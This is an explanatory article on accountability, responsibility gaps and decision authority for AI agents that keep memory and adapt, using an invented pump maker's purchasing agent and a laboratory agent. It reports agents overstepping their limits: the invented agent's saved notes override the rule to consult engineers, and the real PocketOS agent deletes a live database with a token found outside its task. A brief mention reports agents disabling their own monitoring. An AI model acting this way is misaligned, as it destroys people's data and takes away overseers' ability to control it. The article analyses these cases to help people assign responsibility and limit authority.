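# Accountability and decision authority for AI agents that keep memory and adapt in business and research

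## What these agents are and who stands behind them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change things outside it. A program that compares suppliers, picks one and sends the order is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers questions about suppliers is not. The model is usually a large language model, a neural network that takes in text or images and can only produce text. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, turns some of that text into actions, such as a database query, an email, a payment or a command to a laboratory robot.

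Companies and laboratories now give AI agents ongoing tasks, stored memory and credentials. An agent may therefore keep working, and may start to behave differently, long after anyone last examined it. People have to answer for what it does in that time and settle how much it may decide alone.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used products and set a practical threshold instead of a new definition. To be included, a product had to make at least three tool calls (requests from the model to other software) on its own, work from a high-level goal without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer, and handle tasks that were not fully specified. They add that words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention. The same applies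 to "remember" and "learn".

Estimates of how many firms use agents vary widely between surveys. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, which Staufer and colleagues cite with a warning about hype and conflicts of interest, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. In DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses that Britain's technology ministry commissioned in early 2025, 16% used AI of any kind and 7% of those used agentic AI, or about one business in ninety. Much of the gap is probably because the McKinsey figure includes companies that were trying agents but not yet relying on them.

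Both surveys are old for this field, and AI use in general has grown since. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that 35% of firms with ten or more employees used some AI technology in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023, though only 10% of the firms using AI called their use extensive. Shin, Souza and colleagues (2025) list individual laboratory systems in *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* but give no total. One is Berkeley's A-lab, which they credit with synthesising 41 new materials in 17 days.

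### The loop, and what the agent keeps

A pump manufacturer, for example, might use an AI agent to keep its factory supplied with parts. The agent keeps a record of how each supplier has performed and places orders below €10,000 without human approval.

First, the harness collects the stock levels, open orders and any stored notes that look relevant, and gives them to the model with the agent's instructions and a list of its tools. The model then produces either a tool call or a final message. The harness carries out any tool call, such as an order for 400 shaft seals, and returns the result to the model, which produces another tool call or a final message. Finally, the agent stores information for next time, such as "Brandt delivered nine days late in March; use Keller for seals."

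Staufer and colleagues found that deployed agents on several business platforms start when an email arrives or a database entry changes, and no person is involved during the task. People are more involved in setting up these agents than in their work afterward.

The second invented case is a laboratory agent at a university. It looks for a better battery material over six weeks: it proposes a composition, writes instructions for a robot that mixes and heats the powders, reads the measurements and plans the next batch. Its loop is the same, but its mistakes are harder to undo. Shin and colleagues point to irreplaceable samples, expensive equipment and irreversible experiments as constraints that commercial automation mostly does not face. (A purchasing agent can often cancel an order. Nobody can un-heat a sample.)

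An agent's state is whatever it carries from one step or session to the next. The most obvious part is memory, such as the notes about Brandt and Keller. State also includes files, such as the laboratory agent's tables of results, and open tasks, such as seals that the firm has ordered but not received or a furnace that is still hot. The text of the current run is state too, though it usually disappears when the run ends.

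People most easily forget the agent's credentials, which are the passwords, access tokens and payment rights it acts with. These last until someone revokes them. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten governance practitioners and experts at large companies and report that a company's agents usually run with the access rights of whoever created them. One interviewee, in healthcare, described how a colleague with access to patient data builds an agent and shares it, and everyone who can use the agent can then reach the data. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common this is, and Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, a governance vendor. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the interviews, because it follows from how the access rights work.

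### What it means for an agent to adapt

Shin and colleagues, who work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describe fixed workflows and AI agents with one piece of mathematics, the state machine. A state machine has a set of states S, a set of possible inputs Σ, a starting state, some final states, and a transition rule δ that picks the next state. In a fixed workflow the rule is

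δ: S × Σ → S

so the current state and the input settle what happens next. If the pump maker's old software was in the state "seals running low" and received a count under 500, it moved to "order from Brandt", every time. An adaptive workflow, in their terms, also takes in an observation or feedback signal O:

δ: S × Σ × O → S

Now the software can switch to Keller when Brandt's website is down, but someone still wrote both branches in advance. The rule changes only from the next level, learning, where a learning function L produces a new rule from the old one and the history H, written δₜ₊₁ = L(δₜ, H). An optimising system searches for the rule that minimises an objective function. A system at the top of the scale can rewrite its own states, transitions and goals.

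A system becomes harder to check as it gains the ability to change itself. Shin and colleagues write that verification is tractable for a fixed rule but undecidable for a system that rewrites itself, meaning that no general procedure can settle every case. Their framework is conceptual and includes no experiments. In practice, an auditor can still verify a €10,000 limit if separate software enforces it and the agent cannot change that software.

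Their definition of "adaptive" is too narrow for accountability. When the question is whether the agent now acting is still the one someone approved, any agent whose behaviour changes after deployment counts as adaptive. The notation helps to show why such a change is easy to miss, since an agent can change a good deal while its model stays the same. Suppose the pump maker never alters the model. The note about Brandt is stored in S, so δ is unchanged, but the same stock count now leads to a different supplier.

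Agents adapt in at least four ways, and they leave quite different traces.

- Stored memory changes what the agent takes to be the facts. A person can usually read the entries and delete them, but the agent adds to them in the course of ordinary work, and small additions can build up into drift, a gradual move away from what anyone tested.
- Learned procedures change how it goes about the task. After a few urgent orders the agent may save an instruction such as "for rush jobs, skip the second quote". That is a purchasing policy, and nobody in the firm adopted it.
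- Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The developer or the deployer does this deliberately and on a known date. But no line in the weights corresponds to the new behaviour, so the only way to find out what else has moved is to test.
- A vendor may replace the model altogether, sometimes without the customer choosing it. In HubSpot's agent product, according to Staufer and colleagues, model selection happens automatically. Nearly all of the 30 products in their index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so one replacement can alter many companies' agents at once.

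Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, use the term "rule debt" for what the second kind leaves behind. Rule debt builds up when decision rules, such as those for ranking suppliers, move out of a company's formal systems, where they had owners and version histories, and into informal instructions to agents, where they have neither. Staff can create it by typing such instructions, and an agent can create it by saving its own. The paper develops a theory and does not measure how much rule debt real companies have, but in the purchasing case one saved sentence about second quotes is enough to create it.

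### The parties

Several organisations and people are involved with the pump maker's agent, and each has only partial information about it. The developer (called the "provider" in the EU AI Act) is the firm that builds the model or the agent product. Often one firm builds the model and another builds the product. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority.

| Party | In the purchasing case | What it can know | What it can control |
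|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model company and the firm that sells the agent platform | Test results and model versions; usually little about one customer's suppliers | The model, the built-in limits, the timing of updates |
| Tool supplier | A price-comparison service that the agent queries | The requests that reach its own service | What its service returns, and to whom |
| Deployer | The pump maker | Its own policies, the agent's memory, the orders | Goals, permissions, credentials, whether the agent runs at all |
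| User | The buyer who gives the agent a task | The request, and whatever the screen shows | The wording of the task, and often a stop button |
| Affected outsider | Brandt, which loses orders over a note it has never seen | The outcome | Nothing inside the system |

Who knows what about an agent depends on the product. OpenAI builds both the model and the harness of its ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. On business platforms, by contrast, Staufer and colleagues write that the finished agent is a joint product of the platform and its customer, and "neither fully controls or has visibility into the other's contribution". Customers cannot inspect the model, and the platform cannot foresee every use they will make of it. Published documents do not supply the missing information, since for 25 of the 30 products the developer disclosed no internal safety results. No company in the index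 had much control over outside tools, although 20 of the products support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to them.

Outsiders are in the worst position, because 21 of the 30 products had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Business platforms generally leave that duty to the deployer. Brandt may not know that an agent stopped ordering from it, let alone why. These findings describe general-purpose products at the end of 2025. The index leaves out specialised agents and systems that companies keep for internal use, so it covers the purchasing case better than the laboratory one.

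Hydari and Muzaffar argue that responsibility often cannot move along with the work, so the pump maker may not be able to hand both to the platform. An agent makes it easy to pass a task to outside services, but the evidence, the review and the sign-off may have to stay where they were, especially when the output is hard to verify or when responsibility is hard to transfer by contract. The governance staff whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed report that regulators put responsibility on the deployer rather than the model vendor, while deployers find it hard to keep a person watching over every agent.

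### Accountability and its neighbours

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday usage. Bovens compared the word to a dustbin full of good intentions, because people use it for almost anything good about an institution.

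Bovens was writing about European officials and agencies, but his definition also applies to companies. The actor might be the pump maker's head of purchasing, and the forum its managing director or an outside auditor. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), which applies the definition to AI, lists developers, deployers, manufacturers and users as possible actors and a court, a supervisor or an auditor as possible forums. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications of language models, treats the standard of judgement as a separate element. For the head of purchasing, the standard could be a written rule that every order needs two quotes. Without such a rule, the managing director has little to judge a bad order against.

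Two parts of the definition matter most. The first is the possibility of consequences. Bovens held that this possibility separates being held to account from merely providing information, though some scholars thought reporting and debate were enough. The consequences need not be formal, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can still be very effective in securing redress.

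The second is that the account goes to a specific forum, after the fact. A company that publishes all its agent's logs is transparent, but nobody in particular has to read them and nobody has to reply. Accountability also differs from control. The €10,000 limit restricts the agent beforehand, but it doesn't require anyone to explain anything. Bovens acknowledges that accountability and control overlap in practice, since people who expect questions later tend to act differently now.

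It is less clear whether Brandt belongs to any forum. Building on Bovens, Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that being harmed through blameworthy action almost always gives a person a place in the forum and the power to demand explanations. That seems right about what Brandt deserves but optimistic about what Brandt can get. Bovens noted that when public bodies account to clients and interest groups, those groups often lack the power to judge and sanction them.

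Three other concepts are closely related to accountability, and an example of one bad order helps distinguish them. Suppose a warehouse clerk recorded the wrong supplier for the late delivery in March. The agent stored the mistake and moved the seal orders from Brandt to Keller. Keller then failed to deliver, and the factory stopped production for a week.

The clerk's slip, the stored note, the platform's memory feature and Keller's failure all helped cause the lost week of production, but causation alone does not determine who should answer for it. A person is morally responsible for an act if it is fitting to blame or praise them for it, and hardly anyone would blame the clerk for the lost week. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or be penalised for it, and it depends on contracts and statutes that may apply regardless of who deserves blame.

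The head of purchasing may have caused nothing and done nothing blameworthy, but still has to explain to the managing director why an agent could change suppliers based on one note. Bovens describes the same pattern in government, where a minister answers to parliament for the acts of civil servants. A forum may also hold the organisation as a whole to account because it is hard to trace who contributed what. This difficulty is known as the problem of many hands.

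For now, the actor has to be a person or an organisation rather than the agent itself. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, starts from much the same definition and concludes that too much of today's AI does not meet it, because people cannot question it, discuss its answers with it or sanction it. The purchasing agent can at least answer when asked why it dropped Brandt, though its answer may not match the process that led to the order. Sanctioning it is harder. The firm can delete the agent's notes and revoke its credentials, which may well prevent the next bad order, but it is far from obvious that this punishes the agent as a fine or a dismissal punishes a person. The pump maker is the natural first candidate for the actor in this case, since it can read the memory, correct the note about Brandt and switch the agent off.

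## Can an agent's act leave no one responsible?

A company may have to explain what its agent did even if nobody there deserves blame for it. Some philosophers think that learning machines will cause harms for which nobody anywhere deserves blame, even though blame seems fitting. They call this a responsibility gap. The idea is older than today's language models. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias wrote about lifts, a Mars rover and Sony's robot dog.

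### The argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The manual specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for that behaviour. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers for the defect. People who burn their house down with a working candle have themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes, the blame falls on its maker. Either way, the responsible party is whoever had control. Matthias thinks that learning machines can leave nobody in that position. His argument, with a step about the machine itself that later writers made explicit, runs as follows:

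1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. A machine that goes on learning in use will do some things that neither its makers nor its users could control or foresee.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for those things.

Matthias focuses mostly on the loss of control. He imagines a Mars rover that photographs each stretch of ground, stores the picture with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to do so. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover recorded the decisive facts only once it was on Mars. The purchasing agent's note about Brandt works in much the same way.

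He adds that some machines have to make mistakes to improve. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts itself to the results. A lift that learns this way may one day strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, even if a mathematician can prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum. In his view, good statistics don't help because they cannot rule out the particular error.

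*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied the worry to war and added the missing argument against blaming the machine. In its hypothetical case, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack, though not good ones. The programmers may have warned the buyer of the risk. More importantly, if the system has learned to make choices they could not predict, blaming them resembles blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

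Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to change its moral practice and laws. Sparrow instead concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death. But he granted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to long-range artillery, and that requiring a human to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a time.

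### Responsibility for taking the risk

The most common reply is that whoever decided to use the machine is responsible, even if they did not foresee the particular harm, because they knowingly accepted the risk. Artillery crews accept a similar risk when they fire, since they cannot predict where every shell will land. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) extends this reasoning to a commander who knowingly sends out an unpredictable system that then kills civilians, and to a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour.

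Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it fitted badly with the claim that the weapons choose their own targets, since a stray shell doesn't choose anything. But his answer depends on a notion of choice that he admits he leaves somewhat mysterious. When the purchasing agent "chooses" Keller, the order results from the firm's instructions, the stored notes and a model that the firm decided to use. It isn't obvious why such a choice should remove the firm's responsibility.

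Matthias also argues that close supervision is often impossible or too expensive. If a human expert could check every output, he writes, nobody would need the machine. This is persuasive for one of his examples, a system that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas with no pathologist. It is much less persuasive for a manufacturer that installed an agent to save on buyers' time, because a firm that keeps the savings from not checking has chosen the risk that comes with them.

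Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that a gap can arise only when everyone took due care. If an engineer sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to identify or reduce the danger, and it injures bystanders, the engineer is plainly to blame, despite being unable to control or predict the vehicle's movements once it had left. Anyone who ignores a known high risk or intends the harm is also to blame. Königs complains that people who believe in gaps have never specified what cases involving due care look like.

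Some acts by agents presumably do leave no one responsible. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) discusses the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's argument that people who delegate to a machine lose no responsibility at all. On this view, hospital managers who would be responsible for allocating funds badly themselves are just as responsible if they hand the task to software. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate is a separate act, which people can make carefully and blamelessly even when the result is bad. That seems right. Tracing harm back to the decision to deploy an agent identifies someone responsible in most cases where no one seems to be, but not in those where the decision was reasonable.

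In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener asks of the remaining cases who owes an explanation instead of who deserves blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of their own, runs over a child. Most people would be appalled if the driver shrugged and said it had nothing to do with them. Kiener explains this reaction by saying that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, whether or not they were careless. The driver owes the parents an account, even if it is only "I did my best, and what happened was beyond my control".

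On Kiener's view, AI accidents leave too many people answerable rather than too few. In one of his cases, an engineer's software speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear weather. The car's owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. The car crashes, and neither choice alone would have caused it. Both people are answerable for the whole crash, though one may have a stronger duty to answer for it than the other.

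Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof, and other philosophers, including David Shoemaker, deny that the faultless driver is answerable. Even if Kiener is right, answering for a harm is different from deserving blame for it. The argument would establish that somebody has to answer to the victim, which matters a great deal for accountability, but not that anybody is to blame.

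Someone could also volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever autonomous military robots do. A head of purchasing could sign something similar for an agent, and everyone would then know whom to question. It is more doubtful that signing could make that person deserve blame for a purchase they had no means of preventing.

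### Employers, animals and children

The philosopher Sven Nyholm, as Danaher reports, compares the users of autonomous machines to supervisors, who can be responsible for what their staff do without controlling each action. Others compare the machines to trained animals. These comparisons weaken the argument's opening premise because they show that responsibility doesn't require control over every detail.

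Comparisons with employees and dogs fit AI agents imperfectly. An employer usually shares responsibility with an employee, who can explain, apologise and lose a job, but with an agent there is no second person. A dog owner is a closer comparison, since nobody expects the dog to answer for what it does. But people have long experience of how dogs behave, whereas an agent's behaviour can change overnight when a vendor replaces its underlying model.

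Sparrow prefers to compare autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children can make a wide range of decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, yet children cannot bear full responsibility for killing. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons would be in the same position. The example can also support the opposite conclusion, because most people would blame the adults severely for sending children to fight at all, and the children's independence would be one reason for that blame. The comparison therefore does little to excuse a company that deploys an agent it cannot control.

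### One faulty order, with and without learning

Suppose that in July the pump maker's agent buys shaft seals of the right size but the wrong rubber. One fails at a customer's plant, and steam burns a technician.

In the first version, the agent's behaviour is fixed because it stores no notes between runs and the firm has kept the same model since January, when it tested the agent on past orders. The head of purchasing told the agent to buy the cheapest seal that fits but forgot to mention heat resistance. The argument for a responsibility gap fails here because its premise about control and foresight is false. The head of purchasing could have changed the instruction, and a decent test in January would have exposed the mistake, because the agent would have bought the same seal then.

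A fixed agent is not perfectly predictable. Its model might misread one catalogue page in a hundred thousand, an error that no reasonable test would catch. There may then be nobody to blame, but that is true of older technology too. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this.

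In the second version the instructions are better. They require two quotes and a check with the engineers before any change of material, and the agent follows them throughout the January tests. Over the next six months it saves three notes:

- Brandt delivers late, so use Keller for seals. (This is the clerk's recording error.)
- For rush jobs, skip the second quote.
- Engineering takes four days to reply, so on rush jobs treat seals of the same size as equivalent.

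In July a buyer marks an order as urgent, and the three notes together lead the agent to order the wrong rubber from Keller. The technician suffers the same burn.

Nobody wrote the policy that produced this order, and the agent that placed it had changed since the January tests. The clerk, the busy engineers and the buyer each contributed something small, and none of them could have predicted the result. The developer built a memory feature and knew nothing about seals. This is close to the situation Matthias had in mind.

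But the firm could have read the notes. Matthias himself distinguished systems that store what they learn as explicit symbols, which people can inspect and correct, from neural networks, whose knowledge people can only infer from behaviour. He saw no great problem with the symbolic systems. People can inspect an agent's written memory too, although they can't inspect how the model will combine the notes. If nobody looked at the memory for six months, the person whose job it was to look was negligent. If the firm gave nobody that job, whoever set the agent up was negligent, so neither case leaves a responsibility gap.

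A responsibility gap becomes plausible if someone did review the notes every month, found each one sensible, and could not reasonably have foreseen their combined effect. It is more plausible if the agent learned the same habits through retraining, which leaves no notes to review. Blame would then depend on whether the firm tested the agent again after each round of training, and whether it should have retrained an agent it could not test.

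So people are still responsible when an agent learns, but what they are responsible for changes. Their responsibility depends not only on what they did before January, as it almost entirely does with the fixed agent, but also on what they did between January and July.

### Could the agent itself be responsible?

The responsibility gap would close if the agent itself could take the blame. Sparrow argues that this would require far more than intelligence. Blaming a machine means treating it as a suitable target for punishment, and punishment has to make its target suffer in a way that people take seriously. If a court punished the wrong robot, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it something. Such a machine would be a moral person, and armies would have no more right to send it to its death than to send a human soldier.

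Someone who thinks blame does not depend on punishment will find this less convincing. Danaher describes two arguments that a machine might be responsible. Daniel Tigard suggests that some kinds of responsibility may apply to some machines, and Christian List compares AI systems with group agents such as companies, which many people hold responsible even though companies have no feelings. List's comparison has a weakness, because a company contains people who can be ashamed of what it did, lose money over it and change its habits, and the purchasing agent contains no such people.

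Legal personhood is a separate matter, because the law can treat something as a person without supposing that it deserves anything. A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. An example in *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) shows the appeal of giving AI agents this status. A user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several more agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue any of the agents under US law, which treats them as property. The user may say that the copying was too remote from their lawful and very general instruction, and the developer may say that it sold a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang write that autonomy then shields the people involved.

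In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for robots. One argument for it is that the law has extended personhood before. Companies became legal persons, which allowed courts to hold them to their contracts and make them pay for harm.

One objection to making an agent a legal person is that it owns nothing. The firms behind it would have to fund it, and they could give it very little and then tell victims to claim from the agent. It is also unclear who the legal person would be, because an adaptive agent can lose its memory, acquire a new model or run in a hundred copies, and a court would have to determine which of these had caused the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that personhood, like other schemes that pay victims without finding fault, may draw attention away from the people who could have made the system safer.

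Roman law also offers an alternative to personhood. Mukherjee and Chang recount that enslaved people in ancient Rome had no legal personality but often did business with a fund that their master had set aside, the *peculium*. The master was fully liable to the other party for a transaction the master had ordered, but liable only up to the fund's value for one that merely arose from managing the fund. A modern court could likewise let a supplier claim against the company whose agent placed an order, without giving the agent any legal status.

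Mukherjee and Chang want courts to use the agent's design as evidence about the people behind it. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for their intent, its ability to predict results for their foresight, and its safety features for the care they took. This could work well for a fixed agent. If the agent had been learning for six months, a court would also have to separate what the developer designed from what the agent learned on the job, and the evidence for that is likely to be thin.

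### Whether a remaining gap would matter

Some philosophers deny that machines create a responsibility gap. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), as Danaher summarizes it, argues that there is no gap if we can trace the harm to a responsible person. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame, there is still no gap, because the demand for someone to blame was mistaken. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, agree that some harms are blameless and that any blame for the rest falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is whether people have built the machines so that their level of risk is morally acceptable.

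Königs accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist but thinks they are mostly harmless. He argues that careless people would still be to blame, because a gap arises only where everyone took care. This is his reply to the usual fear that people who expect to escape blame will become careless. He adds that victims could still be compensated, because it may be fair to make people pay for damage that was not their fault.

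Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute seems to be partly about how to define "gap". Königs defines it as an absence of responsibility due to a machine's autonomy. He accepts that if the definition also required the absence to be a problem, his claim would be that there are no gaps.

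A more practical difficulty is that negligence needs a standard of care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this objection to Simpson and Müller, who would tolerate blameless accidents once engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible. People roughly know what reasonable care involves for bridges, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write that what it should involve for AI is in dispute, and that leaving the answer to engineers would let the profession decide when its own members are to blame. Königs's reassurance has the same problem. If there is no accepted answer to how often a head of purchasing should read an agent's memory, a firm that never looked can claim that it did what everyone else does.

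Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having. A choice is tragic when two moral demands conflict and any decision leaves something wrong behind, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients. People can pretend the choice wasn't tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it and live with the guilt. Passing it to a machine spares everyone the guilt, since today's machines (Danaher assumes) feel no distress. This works only if people don't then look for a human to blame.

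Danaher considers four objections.

- A lottery would do the same job. Danaher agrees that it sometimes would, but some choices, such as dividing funds between hospitals, require weighing many unequal considerations.
- People remain responsible for choosing to delegate. Danaher accepts this, but thinks that those who delegate a tragic choice with good reason deserve little blame for how it turns out.
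- Companies could use machines to launder decisions that they ought to own. Critics accused Facebook of something like this after its algorithm had helped advertisers target antisemites. Danaher wants an open discussion, before any delegation, of whether the choice is really tragic.
- Programming a machine may make a painful trade-off more explicit and harder to ignore. Danaher concedes that some systems will increase the burden in this way.

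Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems, and buying seals is not a tragic choice. Even where the argument applies, it relieves people only of guilt over the dilemma, and they still have to explain why they gave the decision to a machine.

### Four gaps and many hands

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps, which can occur separately.

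| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise around the faulty seals |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and the notes combined in a way nobody could foresee |
| Moral accountability | People able to explain their actions and reasons to one another | The buyer cannot tell the injured technician why the firm changed suppliers |
| Public accountability | A public body able to explain itself to a public forum | A city waterworks uses the agent, and a private vendor will not disclose how it works |
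| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Nobody at the firm thinks that reading the agent's memory is their job |

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with culpability, and the replies from Königs and Tigard mainly address it too. A company can solve that problem and still have the others. If the head of purchasing neglected the memory, there is someone to blame, but the technician may still get no intelligible explanation. (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reserve Bovens's definition of accountability for public bodies.)

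The gap in active responsibility is probably the most important for agents that learn, because it arises before any harm occurs, when people can still close it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a technology manager who sincerely believes that the firm's products benefit the public and that limiting their bad effects is somebody else's job. They doubt that more explainable software would fix this. An explanation that comes after an accident and that only specialists can follow gives nobody the knowledge or the duty to prevent the next one. They propose designing the whole organisation around "meaningful human control", so that for each significant action at least one person understands both the system and their own role.

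All four gaps can arise without a learning machine. Bureaucracies had the problem of many hands long before AI, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. AI agents add more hands, because several outside firms may have shaped an order along with the deployer's own staff.

When many people contribute to an outcome, the person responsible may be hard to identify, but this differs from a true gap, where no one is responsible. The encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it becomes to work out afterwards who was responsible. In the seal case, someone may have been negligent even if no investigator can establish who. The two situations look the same to the injured technician, but they call for different remedies from the firm, because better records can help identify a responsible person only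 if there is one.

### Blame that lands on the nearest person

When responsibility is hard to assign, people may also blame someone who doesn't deserve it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies that control it. Danaher cites the idea to warn that rushing to find a responsible human can do more harm than the responsibility gap itself.

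In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode, with a human operator on board, struck and killed a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. Mukherjee and Chang recount that prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against the company. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise the legal process for relying on a narrow notion of control and concentrating on the operator. Their criticism does not clear the operator, whose task was to watch the road, but other people had designed the car, chosen the test conditions and decided how much to rely on one person's attention.

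At the pump maker, the obvious candidate for the same treatment is the buyer who marked the July order as urgent, not the head of purchasing, because the buyer is the last human in the log. The buyer had no access to the agent's memory and no reason to think that "urgent" now meant skipping the engineers. Dismissing the buyer might satisfy the customer, but it would leave all three notes in the agent's memory.

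## What an agent may decide on its own

The pump maker told its agent to check with the engineers before any change of material. But that rule existed only as text in the agent's instructions, and three saved notes were enough to make the agent bypass it. The agent was able to buy the wrong seals even though nobody had authorized it to do so.

An agent's capability is what it is able to do, its permission is what its technical access lets it do, and its authority is what someone with the right to decide has entrusted to it. A decision boundary separates what the agent may decide alone from what it must refer to a person or not do at all. Escalation means passing a decision to a person with wider authority.

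O'Reilly Radar's *From capabilities to responsibilities*, an article on agents for high-stakes work, gives examples of agents that are allowed to do less than they are able to do. A trading agent may be able to trade any share but have authority only over orders up to $50,000 in shares that are easy to sell. A hospital agent may be able to move any appointment but have authority only over non-critical outpatient visits, and only within 14 days.

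An agent can also lack the capability to make a decision it is allowed to make. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, imagine a doctor's diagnostic agent that logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it access to every record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only read text. It produces a diagnosis from the text and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. The agent had both permission and authority, since the doctor wanted it to make a recommendation and the portal let it in.

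### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday, 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tests changes, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the company Railway. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets software give commands to another company's system, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task.

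Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it also worked for Railway's other commands, including deletion. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the volume that held the live data, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The next morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

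When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also quoted a rule from its instructions against running destructive commands the user had not requested. The reply, which Crane calls a confession, is better evidence of what the instructions contained than of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards, when asked.

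In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the command and the token but corrects Crane's claim that Railway had no way to narrow a token's access. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already restrict a token to a single project or environment, but the process for creating tokens didn't make this choice obvious, and the token in this case had access to the whole account. Crane also wrote before anyone knew whether the data had survived. Both Crane and Railway later said that the data was back, as Leib (2026) reported for ABC in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

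Nobody at PocketOS had authorized the agent to delete anything. The existing instruction already forbade it, so a stricter one would probably not have helped. A token that could only change domains would have stopped the command, whatever the agent had guessed. Other products have had similar problems. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had interpreted routine instructions as wider permission, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

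### Ways to limit authority

An agent's authority has at least seven dimensions, including spending, which people usually think of first. The limits below are invented to illustrate each dimension for the purchasing agent and the laboratory agent.

| Dimension | Purchasing agent | Laboratory agent |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | May order parts but not change their material | May mix and heat powders but not alter the robot's safety settings |
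| Value | €10,000 an order, €50,000 a month | 20 grams of the scarcest ingredient a week |
| Reversibility | Only orders that the supplier will cancel free of charge | May heat a sample only if half the powder stays in reserve |
| Data | Stock levels and prices, no staff records | Its own measurements, no other group's unpublished results |
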